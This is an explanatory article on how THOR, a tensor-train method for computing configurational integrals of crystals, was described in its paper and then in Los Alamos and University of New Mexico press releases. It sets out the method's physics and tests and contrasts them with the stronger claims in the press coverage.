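# Press coverage of THOR as an AI that solved a century-old physics problem

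## The calculation at the centre of the story

In early 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that an artificial intelligence named THOR had solved a hundred-year-old physics problem in seconds.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and at the University of New Mexico developed THOR (Tensors for High-dimensional Object Representation), a method that computes the configurational integral. This quantity belongs to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the bulk behaviour of matter, such as the pressure in a compressed block of copper, from the behaviour of its atoms. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Truong, Nebgen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to crystals of copper, argon and tin.

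### The configurational integral

In a crystal of N atoms, three coordinates fix the position of each atom, so 3N numbers describe one arrangement of the crystal. Every arrangement has a potential energy U, which depends on the atoms' relative positions. At any temperature T above absolute zero, the atoms vibrate about their usual positions and the crystal passes through an enormous number of arrangements, often those of low energy and rarely those of high energy. The Boltzmann factor, exp(−U/kT), gives the weight of each arrangement, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a temperature into an energy. An arrangement with an energy kT higher than another's has a weight 2.7 times smaller, and one with an energy 10 kT higher has a weight about 22,000 times smaller.

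The configurational integral is the sum, over every possible arrangement of the atoms, of how likely each arrangement is at the given temperature, with the Boltzmann factor as the (relative) measure of likelihood:

Z = ∫ exp(−U/kT) dx₁ dy₁ dz₁ … dx_N dy_N dz_N

The configurational integral Z runs over all 3N position coordinates of the N atoms, which vary continuously. The atoms' speeds do not appear in it. In classical physics, the energy of motion depends only on speeds and the potential energy only on positions, so the full sum over states, called the partition function Q, splits into two factors: Q = Z/(N! Λ^(3N)). The length Λ depends only on the temperature and the mass of the atoms, and is easy to calculate. Z is hard to calculate because it contains all the effects of the forces between the atoms.

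The size of Z means little by itself. What matters for energy and pressure is how its logarithm changes. Write β for 1/kT. Differentiating exp(−βU) with respect to β brings down a factor of −U, so the slope of ln Z is (minus) the average potential energy, with each arrangement counted according to its weight. Adding the energy of motion gives the total:

E = 3NkT/2 − ∂(ln Z)/∂β

The pressure follows in the same way from how ln Z changes with volume, P = kT ∂(ln Z)/∂V. Truong and colleagues estimate each derivative by computing ln Z at two nearby temperatures or volumes, subtracting, and dividing by the step.

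The free energy, F = −kT ln Q, is different because it depends on ln Z itself. Of two crystal structures a material could adopt, the stable one at a given temperature and pressure is the one with the lower Gibbs free energy, F + PV. To compare two forms of tin, Truong and colleagues use (−kT ln Z + PV)/N for each. They can leave out Q's factor for motion because it is the same for both forms at the same temperature.

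A simple example shows why the distinction between a slope and a size matters. For a single atom on a spring of stiffness s, moving along a line, U = sx²/2 and the integral is Z = √(2πkT/s). The average potential energy is then kT/2 for any stiffness, but Z, and therefore the free energy, still depends on s.

### The curse of dimensionality

For most realistic forces no such formula exists, so physicists have to calculate Z numerically. The textbook way to do an integral is to lay a grid of points along the axis, evaluate the function at each point and add up the results. With 100 grid points per variable, an integral over one variable takes 100 evaluations, an integral over two takes 10,000, and each further variable multiplies the number by 100.

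Truong and colleagues give the example of 100 variables with 100 grid points each, which requires 10²⁰⁰ evaluations. A computer that performs 10¹² operations a second would need at least 2 × 10¹⁸⁸ seconds, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁷⁰ times the age of the universe. The work of a grid calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. One hundred variables cover the positions of only 33 atoms.

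Better hardware makes no practical difference, since a machine a million times faster would remove only six of the 188 zeros. A coarser grid does not help either. Two points per variable would still mean about 10³⁰ evaluations, which would take the same computer some 40 billion years. A grid that coarse could also easily miss the sharp peak around the perfect lattice, where nearly all the weight in a crystal lies.

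### How physicists get round the integral

Nobody computes the properties of a crystal on a full grid, and most properties can be computed without Z. The standard alternative is Monte Carlo, which came from Los Alamos itself and replaces the regular grid with random points. In *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) judged an integral over several hundred dimensions "impractical" by the usual numerical methods and used Monte Carlo instead.

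Purely random sampling fails for dense matter because some atoms scattered at random in a small box will almost certainly overlap, which gives the arrangement a huge energy and a negligible weight. Metropolis and colleagues therefore had the computer visit arrangements in proportion to their Boltzmann factors. The computer starts from a regular lattice, shifts one particle by a small random amount and calculates the change in energy. If the energy falls, it keeps the move. If the energy rises by ΔE, it keeps the move with probability exp(−ΔE/kT) and otherwise puts the particle back. It then goes on to the next particle. After many such moves, an unweighted average over the arrangements visited gives the desired property.

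Their test case had 224 rigid discs on a plane, and therefore 448 coordinates. The laboratory's MANIAC computer took about three minutes to try moving every particle once, and four to five hours to calculate each point on the pressure curve, with an average error of about 3 percent. An average is a ratio of two integrals, with Z as the denominator. The method doesn't need to calculate Z because the rule for accepting a move uses only the difference in energy between two arrangements, so Z cancels out.

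Molecular dynamics calculates the same averages by simulating how the atoms move. The computer calculates the force on every atom, moves all of them according to Newton's laws over a tiny time step, then recalculates the forces and repeats. Averages over the resulting trajectory give energy and pressure. Truong and colleagues used steps of 0.2 and 1 femtosecond (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second) in the simulations they checked THOR against. Molecular dynamics also shows how a material changes over time, which Monte Carlo cannot do because it samples only positions.

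Los Alamos National Laboratory's press release on THOR, *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge* (2025), describes both techniques as approximate methods for estimating the configurational integral. However, *Quantitative Equivalence and Performance Comparison of Particle and Field-Theoretic Simulations* explains that a simulation of either kind gives an exact solution for the chosen U if it samples the arrangements adequately and keeps numerical errors under control. But adequate sampling can take a very long run, and an ordinary run estimates averages rather than Z.

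The atom on a spring shows why free energy is hard to calculate. Its average potential energy is kT/2 for every stiffness, so a record of its energy, however long, does not reveal Z. The usual method is thermodynamic integration, which Menon, Lysogorskiy and colleagues (2021) automated in *Automated free energy calculation from atomistic simulations*. It starts from an imaginary crystal in which each atom is attached by a spring to its own lattice site and the atoms exert no forces on each other. A formula gives the free energy of this crystal. The simulation then gradually changes the imaginary crystal's energy function into the real one's. The difference in free energy is the work done during this change minus the energy dissipated. Running the change forwards and backwards and combining the two results cancels the dissipated part.

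The indirect method gives good results. For iron, Menon and colleagues reached a precision of 0.1 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom with a blend lasting 50 picoseconds of simulated time. For titanium, they found a melting point of 1,913 kelvin, compared with 1,918 in earlier work using the same model of the forces. However, tracing the boundary between two crystal structures requires a lot of computing because it takes many such runs.

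THOR was also not the first attempt to calculate the sum over states more directly. In *Comparison of Two Efficient Methods for Calculating Partition Functions*, Gong, Ning and colleagues (2019) tested a form of Monte Carlo and their own "direct integral approach" on solid argon. They compared the resulting energies and pressures with those from molecular dynamics and experiment.

### Where the energies come from

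All of these methods need a value of U for any arrangement the computer may try, but none of them provides it. The value comes from an interatomic potential, a formula or trained model that gives the energy of a set of atoms from their positions. In principle the energy follows from the Schrödinger equation for the electrons, but solving even simplified versions at every step is slow, so simulations mostly use a faster approximation.

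The older stand-ins are formulas that physicists designed with the type of bonding in mind. The Lennard-Jones potential, for example, describes a pair of atoms with two adjustable numbers, one for the strength of their attraction and one for their size. Machine-learned potentials use a far more flexible function, often a neural network, fitted to a set of quantum-mechanical calculations. According to Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials*, the learned potentials typically have errors of a few thousandths to a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom, often ten times smaller than those of the formulas, but need a lot of training data. Jacobs and colleagues also consider the border between the two kinds somewhat arbitrary. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, show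 that a classical formula for metals, the embedded-atom method, fits into the same mathematical expansion as many of the learned models.

Truong and colleagues used physics-based potentials for copper and tin, and a neural network potential called HIP-NN for argon. The choice of potential is separate from the choice of method. Monte Carlo, molecular dynamics and THOR can all use the same U, and if U describes copper badly, calculating Z perfectly will not correct the error.

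### Tensor networks and neural networks

A tensor here is a table of numbers with any number of indices. A list has one index and a spreadsheet has two (row and column). The Boltzmann factor on the grid from the earlier example is a tensor with 100 indices and 10²⁰⁰ entries, too many for any computer to store.

The calculation may not need the full table. Suppose there are only two variables, x and y, and the energy is the sum of one part that depends on x and another that depends on y. The Boltzmann factor is then a product, f(x) times g(y). On a grid of 100 by 100 points, two lists of 100 numbers replace a table of 10,000. The sum over the whole table equals the sum of the first list times the sum of the second, so it can be computed without writing out the table.

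When the variables do affect one another, a single product no longer suffices, but a chain of small tables may. A tensor network is a collection of small tensors joined by shared indices, over which one sums; Waintal, Huang and Groth (2026), in *Who can compete with quantum computers?*, give a full introduction. The tensor train is the version in which the small tensors form a line, one for each index of the large table:

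F(i₁, i₂, …, i_d) ≈ G₁(i₁) G₂(i₂) … G_d(i_d)

Each G on the right is a small matrix that depends on only one index (at the two ends, a row and a column). The size of the matrix is called the rank. Rank one gives the simple product above, which treats the variables as independent. At rank two, the example with 100 variables needs about 40,000 numbers instead of 10²⁰⁰. To integrate, one sums each G over its index and multiplies the resulting matrices, so one sum over 100 dimensions becomes 100 sums over one dimension each. This reduction depends on the rank staying small, and it disappears for functions whose variables interact in complicated ways, because the rank grows.

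The small tensors can be computed from a limited sample of the large table's entries, which THOR does with an algorithm called TT-cross. *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks* (2026) gives the number of evaluations for a closely related algorithm as on the order of the number of variables, times the grid points per variable, times the square of the rank. Mathematicians and physicists had applied the idea to integrals before THOR. In *Calculating Feynman diagrams with matrix product states* (2026), Waintal recounts how a group studying electrons in nanoscale devices used Monte Carlo to evaluate its integrands about a billion times per calculation, until it found that it could represent the integrand as a tensor network and integrate that network exactly.

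A neural network is also a compact stand-in for a complicated function, but it is obtained by training on examples. It consists of layers of adjustable weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. Training compares the output with known examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For the argon potential, Truong and colleagues ran 425 quantum-mechanical calculations on small groups of atoms and trained HIP-NN on 80 percent of them.

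A neural network's weights come from training on data, whereas a tensor train can be built directly from the values of a known function. Given U, anyone can calculate exp(−U/kT) for a single arrangement, but adding it up over all arrangements requires a more compact form. Waintal and colleagues do describe their version of the construction as a learning algorithm, because it selects which entries to look up and fills in the rest from a tiny fraction of them. They also note that, unlike deep neural networks, it does not adjust weights by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, and that its result is easy to integrate, but it works for a narrower range of functions. The calculation for argon uses both methods, with the neural network supplying U and the tensor train adding up exp(−U/kT).

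## What the paper reports

Truong and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 27 May 2025. Physical Review Materials published it on 27 August, according to the science news site SciTechDaily. A manuscript dated 26 July describes the method and the tests. It refers to a tensor-train or TT-cross method and does not use the name THOR.

Truong and colleagues argue that physicists have tried for over a century to derive the properties of matter from the motions of its atoms, but that the curse of dimensionality has made the necessary configurational integral "analytically and numerically intractable". They consider two existing methods, molecular dynamics and Monte Carlo, each limited in accuracy, timescale or convergence. They argue that tensor trains now make it possible to evaluate the integral itself for crystals, and to do so "from first principles". Here that phrase can only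 mean that the integral is computed directly, since the energies still come from interatomic potentials. In materials physics it usually means starting from quantum mechanics.

### A grid around the perfect crystal

The calculation starts from the arrangement with the lowest energy, in which every atom sits exactly on its lattice site. For each of the 3N coordinates, Truong and colleagues choose an interval centred on the coordinate's value in this perfect crystal and place n grid points along it. They assume that the Boltzmann factor has one dominant peak, at the centre of the grid. This assumption is reasonable for a solid well below its melting point, where atoms stay near their sites, but it fails for a liquid, whose atoms have no lattice sites.

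Each grid point is one arrangement of the atoms, labelled by 3N whole numbers, and the table F lists the Boltzmann factor of every arrangement. The integral becomes a weighted sum over the table:

Z ≈ Σ w(i₁) w(i₂) … w(i_3N) F(i₁, i₂, …, i_3N)

The weights w come from an ordinary rule for numerical integration. In the simplest rule, every weight equals the grid spacing.

The reference simulations for copper and argon used a block of crystal that repeats the face-centred cubic unit four times in each direction. With the usual four atoms per unit, the block has 256 atoms and 768 coordinates. At 100 grid points per coordinate, the table for it would have 10¹⁵³⁶ entries.

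The tensor train avoids the sum over all of them. Truong and colleagues sum each small matrix G_k of the chain over its own index,

R_k = Σ w(i) G_k(i) M_k

and multiply the results, Z ≈ R₁R₂ … R_3N. (M_k is a small matrix that joins one link of the chain to the next.) For the block of 256 atoms, 768 sums of 100 terms each replace the sum over the whole table.

All this presupposes the matrices G_k, and the difficulty lies in finding them without first filling in the table.

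### How TT-cross rebuilds a table from a few lines

TT-cross reconstructs a table from a few of its rows and columns. In a multiplication table, for example, someone who knows only the row for 3 and the column for 4 can work out 7 × 8. The known column has 28 in row 7, the known row has 24 in column 8, and the two cross at 12, so the missing entry is 28 × 24 / 12 = 56. One row and one column are enough because the table has rank one, meaning that every entry is a number that depends on the row times a number that depends on the column.

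A table of higher rank needs more rows and columns. The entries where they cross form a small matrix S, and multiplying by the inverse of S replaces dividing by 12. Erpenbeck, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Tensor Train Continuous Time Solver for Quantum Impurity Models*, note that the reconstruction always reproduces the chosen rows and columns exactly. It reproduces the whole table exactly if the table's rank equals the number of chosen rows and S has an inverse. Otherwise, the accuracy depends on the choice of rows and columns.

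A good choice makes the determinant of S as large as possible in absolute value, which mathematicians call the maximum-volume principle. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large tables. In practice, programs use a quick search that finds a good choice.

A table with 3N indices needs the same step many times. The algorithm first treats i₁ as the row number and the other indices together as a single column number. It picks rows and columns, which gives the first link of the chain. Then it regroups what remains so that i₂ joins the row number, and continues this way to the last index. Standard versions start with a trial set of crossing points, or pivots, and sweep back and forth along the chain looking for better ones.

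A crystal's Boltzmann factor is a very hard table to search this way, because nearly all its weight sits in a tiny region. A rough illustration is a set of 768 independent springs, with a grid that reaches four standard deviations to either side of each resting point. An arrangement picked at random from this grid typically has a weight around 10⁻⁸⁸⁹ of the perfect crystal's. Double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero, so a search that starts in the wrong place would find zeros in almost every direction, with nothing to lead it towards the peak.

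Truong and colleagues write that standard TT-cross, applied to the Boltzmann factor, often produces large errors or undesirably high ranks. In *Inchworm Tensor Train Hybridization Expansion Quantum Impurity Solver*, Yu, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2025) use the algorithm for electrons and describe related "ergodicity problems", in which the search never reaches some parts of the table and returns a misleading result. They respond by adding random noise to the search. Truong and colleagues can skip the search because the location of the peak in a crystal is known beforehand.

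### The rank-one formula

At rank one, S is a single number, so the maximum-volume principle selects the largest entry in the table, which is the entry for the perfect crystal. For each of the 3N coordinates, one line of the table passes through this entry. Truong and colleagues call these lines fibres. Along a fibre, one atom moves in one direction while every other coordinate keeps its lattice value.

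Write f_k for the list of n Boltzmann factors along fibre k, I_k for their weighted sum, and f̄ for the value at the peak. The rule from the multiplication table, extended from two factors to 3N, then gives

F(i₁, …, i_3N) ≈ f₁(i₁) f₂(i₂) … f_3N(i_3N) / f̄^(3N−1)

Z ≈ I₁ I₂ … I_3N / f̄^(3N−1)

The proof applies the two-factor rule 3N − 1 times and splits off one index each time.

Symmetry now removes most of the remaining work. In a perfect crystal where all atoms are of one kind and occupy equivalent positions, every atom has the same three sums, so three fibres replace 3N. In the face-centred cubic, body-centred cubic and diamond structures, the x, y and z directions are equivalent as well, and one sum is left:

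Z ≈ I^(3N) / f̄^(3N−1)

With 100 grid points, the integral over all the atoms of a copper crystal takes 100 energy calculations.

The physical content of the formula is easier to see in logarithms. Let U₀ be the energy of the perfect crystal, and let z = I/f̄. Then

ln Z ≈ −U₀/kT + 3N ln z

where z is a one-dimensional integral of exp(−ΔU/kT), and ΔU is the energy it costs to move one coordinate of one atom. So rank one describes an atom that rattles in a cage of motionless neighbours, and then assumes that all the other atoms do the same independently. For small vibrations this is the imaginary crystal of separate springs from which thermodynamic integration starts, with the stiffness of the springs taken from the real potential. The fibre also captures any departure from springlike behaviour when the atom moves further out along that one direction.

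### What rank one leaves out

Real neighbours move, and they tend to move together. The following example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Take two coordinates with the energy

U = a(x² + y²)/2 − cxy

Here a is the stiffness of each coordinate while the other stays at rest, and c couples the two. When c is positive, moving both in the same direction takes less energy than moving them in opposite directions.

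The two fibres run along y = 0 and x = 0, where the coupling term vanishes. Each contributes √(2π/βa), and since f̄ = 1, the results compare as follows:

rank one: Z = 2π/(βa)

exact: Z = 2π/(β√(a² − c²))

The rank-one result equals the exact value multiplied by √(1 − c²/a²), so it is too small. At c/a = 0.5 it is 13 percent too low, which makes the free energy 0.144 kT too high. At c/a = 0.9 it is 56 percent too low, and the free energy is 0.83 kT too high.

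The average potential energy is still exactly right at any coupling strength. Both expressions are a constant divided by β, and the slope of ln Z with respect to β does not depend on the constant, so both give kT.

The exact ln Z exceeds the rank-one value by −½ ln(1 − c²/a²), so the error in the rank-one pressure is kT times the rate at which this term changes with volume. The pressure is right only if compression raises a and c in the same proportion, which keeps c/a constant. Two of the authors, Alexandrov and Petsev, extend the work to crystals of two elements in *TT-SCHA for Thermodynamics of Binary Alloys* (2026). They prove a general form of this result for small vibrations, in which the coupling factor changes the pressure but not the energy.

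A long chain of identical atoms joined by identical springs is a little closer to a crystal. If each spring has stiffness K, the stiffness for an atom between two motionless neighbours is 2K and its coupling to each neighbour is K, so the ratio of coupling to stiffness is 0.5 for any K. The rank-one approximation overestimates the chain's free energy by ½ ln 2 × kT, or 0.35 kT, per atom. This error does not depend on K, so compressing the chain does not change it, and both the energy and the pressure are exact.

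This suggests why such a crude approximation might work for copper. If one kind of bond supplies nearly all the stiffness, compression strengthens every spring in about the same proportion, and the error in ln Z hardly changes with volume. The free energy is still wrong, though. For any crystal of springs, its error always has the same sign, because Hadamard's inequality guarantees that rank one never overestimates Z. The size of the error depends on how the bonds are arranged, so it will generally differ between two crystal structures.

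### The second pivot

Rank two lets the tensor train record, to some extent, that atoms move together. Truong and colleagues build it from another symmetry. Shifting the whole crystal doesn't change the distances between atoms, so the energy stays the same. On their grid, where every coordinate has the same set of displacements, such a shift raises all 3N indices by the same amount. All the entries with equal indices, F(1, 1, …, 1), F(2, 2, …, 2) and so on, therefore have the peak value f̄. These entries form what the authors call the super-diagonal, so the sharp peak is the top of a long, narrow ridge.

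The first pivot is again the perfect crystal, and the second is the same crystal shifted by a small distance δ along the ridge. Their weights are the diagonal entries of the 2 × 2 matrix S. The off-diagonal entries are the weights of arrangements in which only some coordinates have shifted. These arrangements squeeze or stretch bonds, so their weights are close to zero if the Boltzmann factor is steep enough. The determinant of S is then close to f̄², the largest value it can have when no entry exceeds f̄. The two pivots can therefore be chosen without a search and are nearly the best possible.

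Each interior link of the chain now holds four fibres instead of one, because the indices to its left can take the values of either pivot, and so can the indices to its right. The links are 2 × 2 matrices, and the same construction extends to rank r with r points on the ridge.

For cubic crystals of one element, Truong and colleagues treat all the interior links, and all the matrices joining them, as identical, so one link is enough for a crystal of any size. This step seems to depend heavily on the steepness assumption, because shifting one atom against the rest of the crystal takes a different amount of energy from shifting one half against the other. The corresponding matrices agree only if both weights are negligible.

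The benefit of a second pivot also depends on its position. In the two-coordinate illustration with c/a = 0.5, adding a second pivot at x = y = 2√(kT/a) reduces the shortfall in Z from 13 percent to 8 percent. Placing the two pivots on either side of the peak, at x = y = ±√(kT/a), would reduce it to 1.4 percent. These percentages do not apply to a crystal, because the illustration has no true ridge, as moving both coordinates together still requires some energy.

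### Copper and argon

Truong and colleagues compared the method with molecular dynamics, using the same interatomic potential for both. This is the right way to test the integration, because any fault in the potential affects both results equally and the comparison isolates the tensor train's error.

For each material, the researchers fixed the density and placed the atoms on their lattice sites with the Atomic Simulation Environment, a standard software package. They then used the simulation program LAMMPS to calculate the energies along the chosen fibres. They obtained the energy and pressure from differences in ln Z, reducing the steps in temperature and volume until the results became stable.

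The reference simulations used the 4 × 4 × 4 cell at constant volume, with a thermostat to hold the temperature. Each ran for 20,000 steps of 0.2 femtoseconds, or 4 picoseconds. A copper atom completes a vibration in very roughly 0.2 picoseconds, so a run covers only about twenty vibrations. Averaging over all the atoms in the cell reduces the noise, but the reference values still have a statistical error, and the manuscript does not give its size.

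Truong and colleagues modelled copper at densities of 8.94, 9.21 and 9.49 grams per cubic centimetre. The lowest is close to the density of ordinary copper, and the highest is about 6 percent above it. They used a tight-binding potential, a formula that approximates the bonding effect of a metal's shared electrons. They report "excellent agreement" with molecular dynamics for the energy and the pressure at all three densities, at both rank one and rank two, and conclude that copper needs only rank one. They show the agreement in graphs and give no percentage for the remaining differences.

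The energy curves are the weaker half of this evidence. In a crystal with small vibrations, the total energy is close to U₀ + 3NkT. The potential gives U₀ directly, and a rank-one approximation gives the correct second term however strongly the atoms are coupled, as in the two-coordinate example. The curves therefore test only the departure from springlike behaviour.

The pressure is more informative, although part of it is also guaranteed. From the rank-one formula,

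P ≈ −dU₀/dV + 3NkT × d(ln z)/dV

The first term is the pressure of the motionless crystal and is exact at any rank. The second term comes from the vibrations and would be affected by any change in the coupling with volume. Agreement across three densities is therefore evidence that the coupling in this model of copper changes little, or at least that its effect is small compared with the total pressure.

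For argon, the densities were 3.23, 3.35 and 3.48 grams per cubic centimetre, about twice the density of solid argon at ordinary pressure. The neural-network potential HIP-NN supplied the energies. A rank-one approximation was not accurate enough for argon. Rank two "consistently improves the approximation" for both energy and pressure and comes closer to the simulations at all three densities.

Springlike coupling, however strong, cannot explain why the energy needs rank two. If the error at rank one is genuine, it must come from forces that depart from springlike behaviour in a way that involves several coordinates at once, which separate fibres cannot represent.

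Truong and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the type of potential. HIP-NN is not pairwise, meaning that its energy is not a sum of separate contributions from pairs of atoms, and they say they used it mainly to demonstrate that such potentials require higher ranks. The tests do not settle this, because the potentials for copper and tin are not pairwise either and both worked at rank one. The attractive part of the tight-binding formula for copper contains the square root of a sum over an atom's neighbours, and the potential for tin has terms that involve several atoms at once.

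The argon test also changed the element, the potential and the degree of compression at the same time. Separating their effects would require running argon at the same densities with a pairwise formula such as Lennard-Jones, to see whether rank one is then enough, but the manuscript reports no such run. The argon results do show that the method can take its energies from a learned potential, and that for at least one such potential a second pivot brings its results closer to those of molecular dynamics.

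### The two forms of tin

The third test concerns free energy, for which calculating Z directly is most useful. Tin has a grey form, α-tin, with the diamond cubic structure, and a metallic form, β-tin, with a body-centred tetragonal structure. Truong and colleagues computed the line of temperatures and pressures at which one form changes into the other. They used a "modified embedded atom" potential developed by Ko and colleagues because it is known to reproduce this transition well and is fast enough to run the many simulations in the reference calculation.

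That reference came from Calphy, Menon and colleagues' program for automated thermodynamic integration. Truong and colleagues ran it for both structures at 41 pressures, spaced 0.05 gigapascals apart from 0 to 2 gigapascals, and swept the temperature between 100 and 600 kelvin at each pressure. Each of the 82 sweeps took 50,000 steps of 1 femtosecond, after 10,000 steps to let the crystal settle.

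For the tensor-train line, Truong and colleagues computed ln Z and the pressure for each form at temperatures 25 kelvin apart, and looked for the temperature at which the two forms had equal Gibbs free energies. A tensor train of rank one was sufficient. Because β-tin is not cubic, the single-sum formula does not apply to it, and the calculation needs separate sums for inequivalent directions. The tensor-train method still relied partly on simulation here, because they used molecular dynamics to prepare the starting crystals at each pressure.

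The resulting line lies in "close agreement" with the reference, at a cost of about 5 core hours against 2,560.

This is the most demanding of the three tests, and its result is the most surprising. A constant error in ln Z does not affect the energy or the pressure, but it cancels in a comparison of Gibbs free energies only if it is the same for both structures. The rank-one error for the one-dimensional chain of springs was 0.35 kT per atom. In α-tin each atom has four nearest neighbours in a regular tetrahedron, whereas in β-tin it has four close neighbours and two slightly further away, and the rank-one formula does not guarantee equal errors for two such different arrangements.

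A rough estimate shows how closely rank one's errors in the two forms of tin would have to match. In real tin, the transition at about 13 °C involves an entropy change of roughly 0.9k per atom. An error of 0.05 kT in the difference between the two free energies would move the transition by about 16 kelvin, which is less than one step of the temperature grid. An error of 0.35 kT would move it by more than 100 kelvin, which would be obvious on the graph. So either the errors in the two forms largely cancel, or some other error compensates for them. The manuscript does not discuss this, and one transition in one element is not enough to tell whether the same would happen elsewhere.

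### Crystals of identical particles

Truong and colleagues limit their results to "crystalline solids with identical particles". The general rank-one formula, with its 3N separate fibres, would apply to any crystal with one dominant peak. The reduction to one fibre or three depends on all the atoms being equivalent, and the authors state their rank-two result only for identical particles. They are "optimistic" that further study of the Boltzmann factor and its symmetries will let them extend the method.

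Truong and colleagues narrowed their wording of this limit before publication. In the abstract of May 2025, they called sharply peaked Boltzmann factors typical "in crystalline solids". They changed this to "typical for identical-particle crystals" in July and kept that wording in the journal. In the journal's abstract, they also stopped calling the approach "novel" and specified that the copper and argon results are for "high (GPa) pressures", a condition missing from both earlier versions. One gigapascal is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. All three abstracts end with the claim that the method reproduces the simulations "within seconds of computation time".

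## The laboratories' announcement and its path into the news

Los Alamos National Laboratory introduced the word "AI" into the story nineteen days after the paper appeared. On Monday 15 September 2025, it announced that an "AI tensor network-based computational framework" had cracked a 100-year-old physics challenge. The University of New Mexico posted an almost identical text the next day. Each institution puts its own name first in the opening sentence, and the university adds two paragraphs about its professor Dimiter Petsev, one of the paper's six authors. These differences help show which version a later writer used.

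### The release beside the paper

Most of the release's substance comes from the paper, but its wording is usually stronger.

| Point | Truong and colleagues | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Name | a tensor-train method | "THOR AI" |
| Technique | "a custom TT-cross interpolation" | a custom variant of "tensor train cross interpolation" |
| Age | physicists have sought to derive the properties of matter from its atoms "for over a century" | "a 100-year-old physics challenge" |
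| Achievement | "solving" configurational integrals | "cracks" in the headline, "addresses" in the first sentence |
| Accuracy | "excellent agreement" for copper, "close agreement" for tin | "without loss of accuracy" |
| Time | "within seconds of computation time"; for tin, about 5 core hours against 2,560 | "in seconds rather than thousands of hours"; "more than 400 times faster" |
| Materials | "crystalline solids with identical particles" | "materials across diverse physical conditions" |

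Truong and colleagues do not call the method AI in the paper, and they use "machine learning" only for interatomic potentials such as the one for argon. Los Alamos put "AI" in the headline, the subheading and the method's name. It also wrote that the framework evaluates partial differential equations as well as configurational integrals, though Truong and colleagues solve no such equations in the paper. The phrase fits the group's earlier work, a tensor-train method for the equations that describe how neutrons move through matter. Los Alamos National Laboratory had announced that method sixteen months earlier in *Tensor network approach achieves record yottabyte compression solving neutron transport equations* (2024).

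The release describes the mathematics fairly well. It names the interpolation technique, explains the tensor train as a chain of small connected components and mentions crystal symmetry. Los Alamos wrote that the custom variant "identifies the important crystal symmetries", but in the paper the researchers identify them from the crystal's known structure.

Later writers built on that verb. Inside Telecom, a trade site, wrote in an undated article titled *AI Cracks Code that Stumped Physicists for 100 Years* that the technique "allows the AI to identify essential symmetries in materials". It also suggested that THOR can uncover physical laws that humans never derived, but neither the paper nor the release supports this.

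The phrase "without loss of accuracy" is stronger than the paper's claims. For argon, Truong and colleagues had to use rank two because rank one was not accurate enough. The release does not mention ranks, so its readers could not tell that the method's accuracy depends on this setting or that argon needed a higher value. Los Alamos also wrote that THOR reproduces "the best Los Alamos simulations". The paper's reference simulations used two publicly available programs, and Truong and colleagues do not describe them as the laboratory's best.

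The times in the release seem to come from two different places. "In seconds" follows the paper's abstract, while "thousands of hours" and "more than 400 times faster" fit the comparison for tin. Los Alamos left out the core hours, so a reader could easily miss that a job of 2,560 hours, made 400 times faster, still takes more than six hours.

The release mentions crystals but not that all the atoms in them must be of one kind, and this omission affected later coverage more than any other. The release also presents copper and argon as examples of "metals" and "noble gases at high pressure". An alloy designer who read it would reasonably assume that THOR already worked for alloys.

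### The reasons behind the words

Nobody quoted in either version explains why THOR counts as AI. Truong uses the name "THOR AI", and both institutions introduce Boian Alexandrov, who led the project, as a "senior AI scientist", but both researchers discuss statistical mechanics and materials. The laboratory had given a reason in its 2024 announcement of the neutron method, crediting the result to "data science and machine learning (an application of artificial intelligence)". Truong, quoted in that announcement, called tensor networks "a new frontier of mathematical modeling" and did not mention AI.

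The label predates 2024. Five of the paper's six authors, all except Petsev, belong to the team behind SmartTensors, a suite of programs that won an R&D 100 award, an American prize for new technology, in 2021. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Unsupervised AI for Big-Data Analytics* presents SmartTensors as unsupervised machine learning, which looks for patterns in data without labelled examples. The programs' uses include sorting large collections of text by topic and detecting malware, and the laboratory also lists "high-dimensional integrals". THOR seems to have inherited the label from this older software, although a configurational integral involves no data set to search for patterns.

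The figure of a hundred years comes from the paper's opening sentence, where it is the age of a whole research programme. In the release, Truong applies it to the competing methods, saying the breakthrough "replaces century-old simulations and approximations" with a first-principles calculation. Some of the approximations may be that old, but the simulations are not, since Metropolis and colleagues published theirs in 1953.

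The press office may also have influenced the phrase. On 10 September, five days before the THOR release, it published Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Quantum computers tackle a century‑old math puzzle* (2025), about an unrelated problem concerning symmetry groups. The two headlines suggest that the age of a problem appealed to whoever wrote them, though two in one week are weak evidence of a house style.

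Support for "cracks" comes mostly from Petsev, whom only the New Mexico version quotes. Alexandrov says only that the integral is "notoriously difficult and time-consuming to evaluate". Petsev says that solving it directly "has been considered impossible", because it often has thousands of dimensions and classical integration would take longer than the age of the universe. This is true of summing over a full grid, but nobody uses that method for a crystal.

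Petsev adds that tensor networks offer "a new standard of accuracy and efficiency" for benchmarking other approaches. Both versions of the announcement instead support the phrase "without loss of accuracy" by reporting that THOR reproduces the results of simulations. Petsev's remark reverses the roles in the paper, which uses molecular dynamics as the standard for testing the tensor train.

The New Mexico version also describes how the project began, in much more modest terms than the headline. The group already had its computational methods when Alexandrov described them to Petsev, who thought of applying them to the configurational integral "as a test problem".

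### The first news stories

News coverage seems to have started in the week of the release. *US lab solves 100-year-old physics puzzle by cracking curse of dimensionality* reports that scientists unveiled an AI framework "on Monday", which fits 15 September 2025. The story appears on a Turkish website that credits it to Interesting Engineering, a technology news outlet, so it is probably a repost. It names Los Alamos before New Mexico and does not quote Petsev, as one would expect if the writer used the Los Alamos version.

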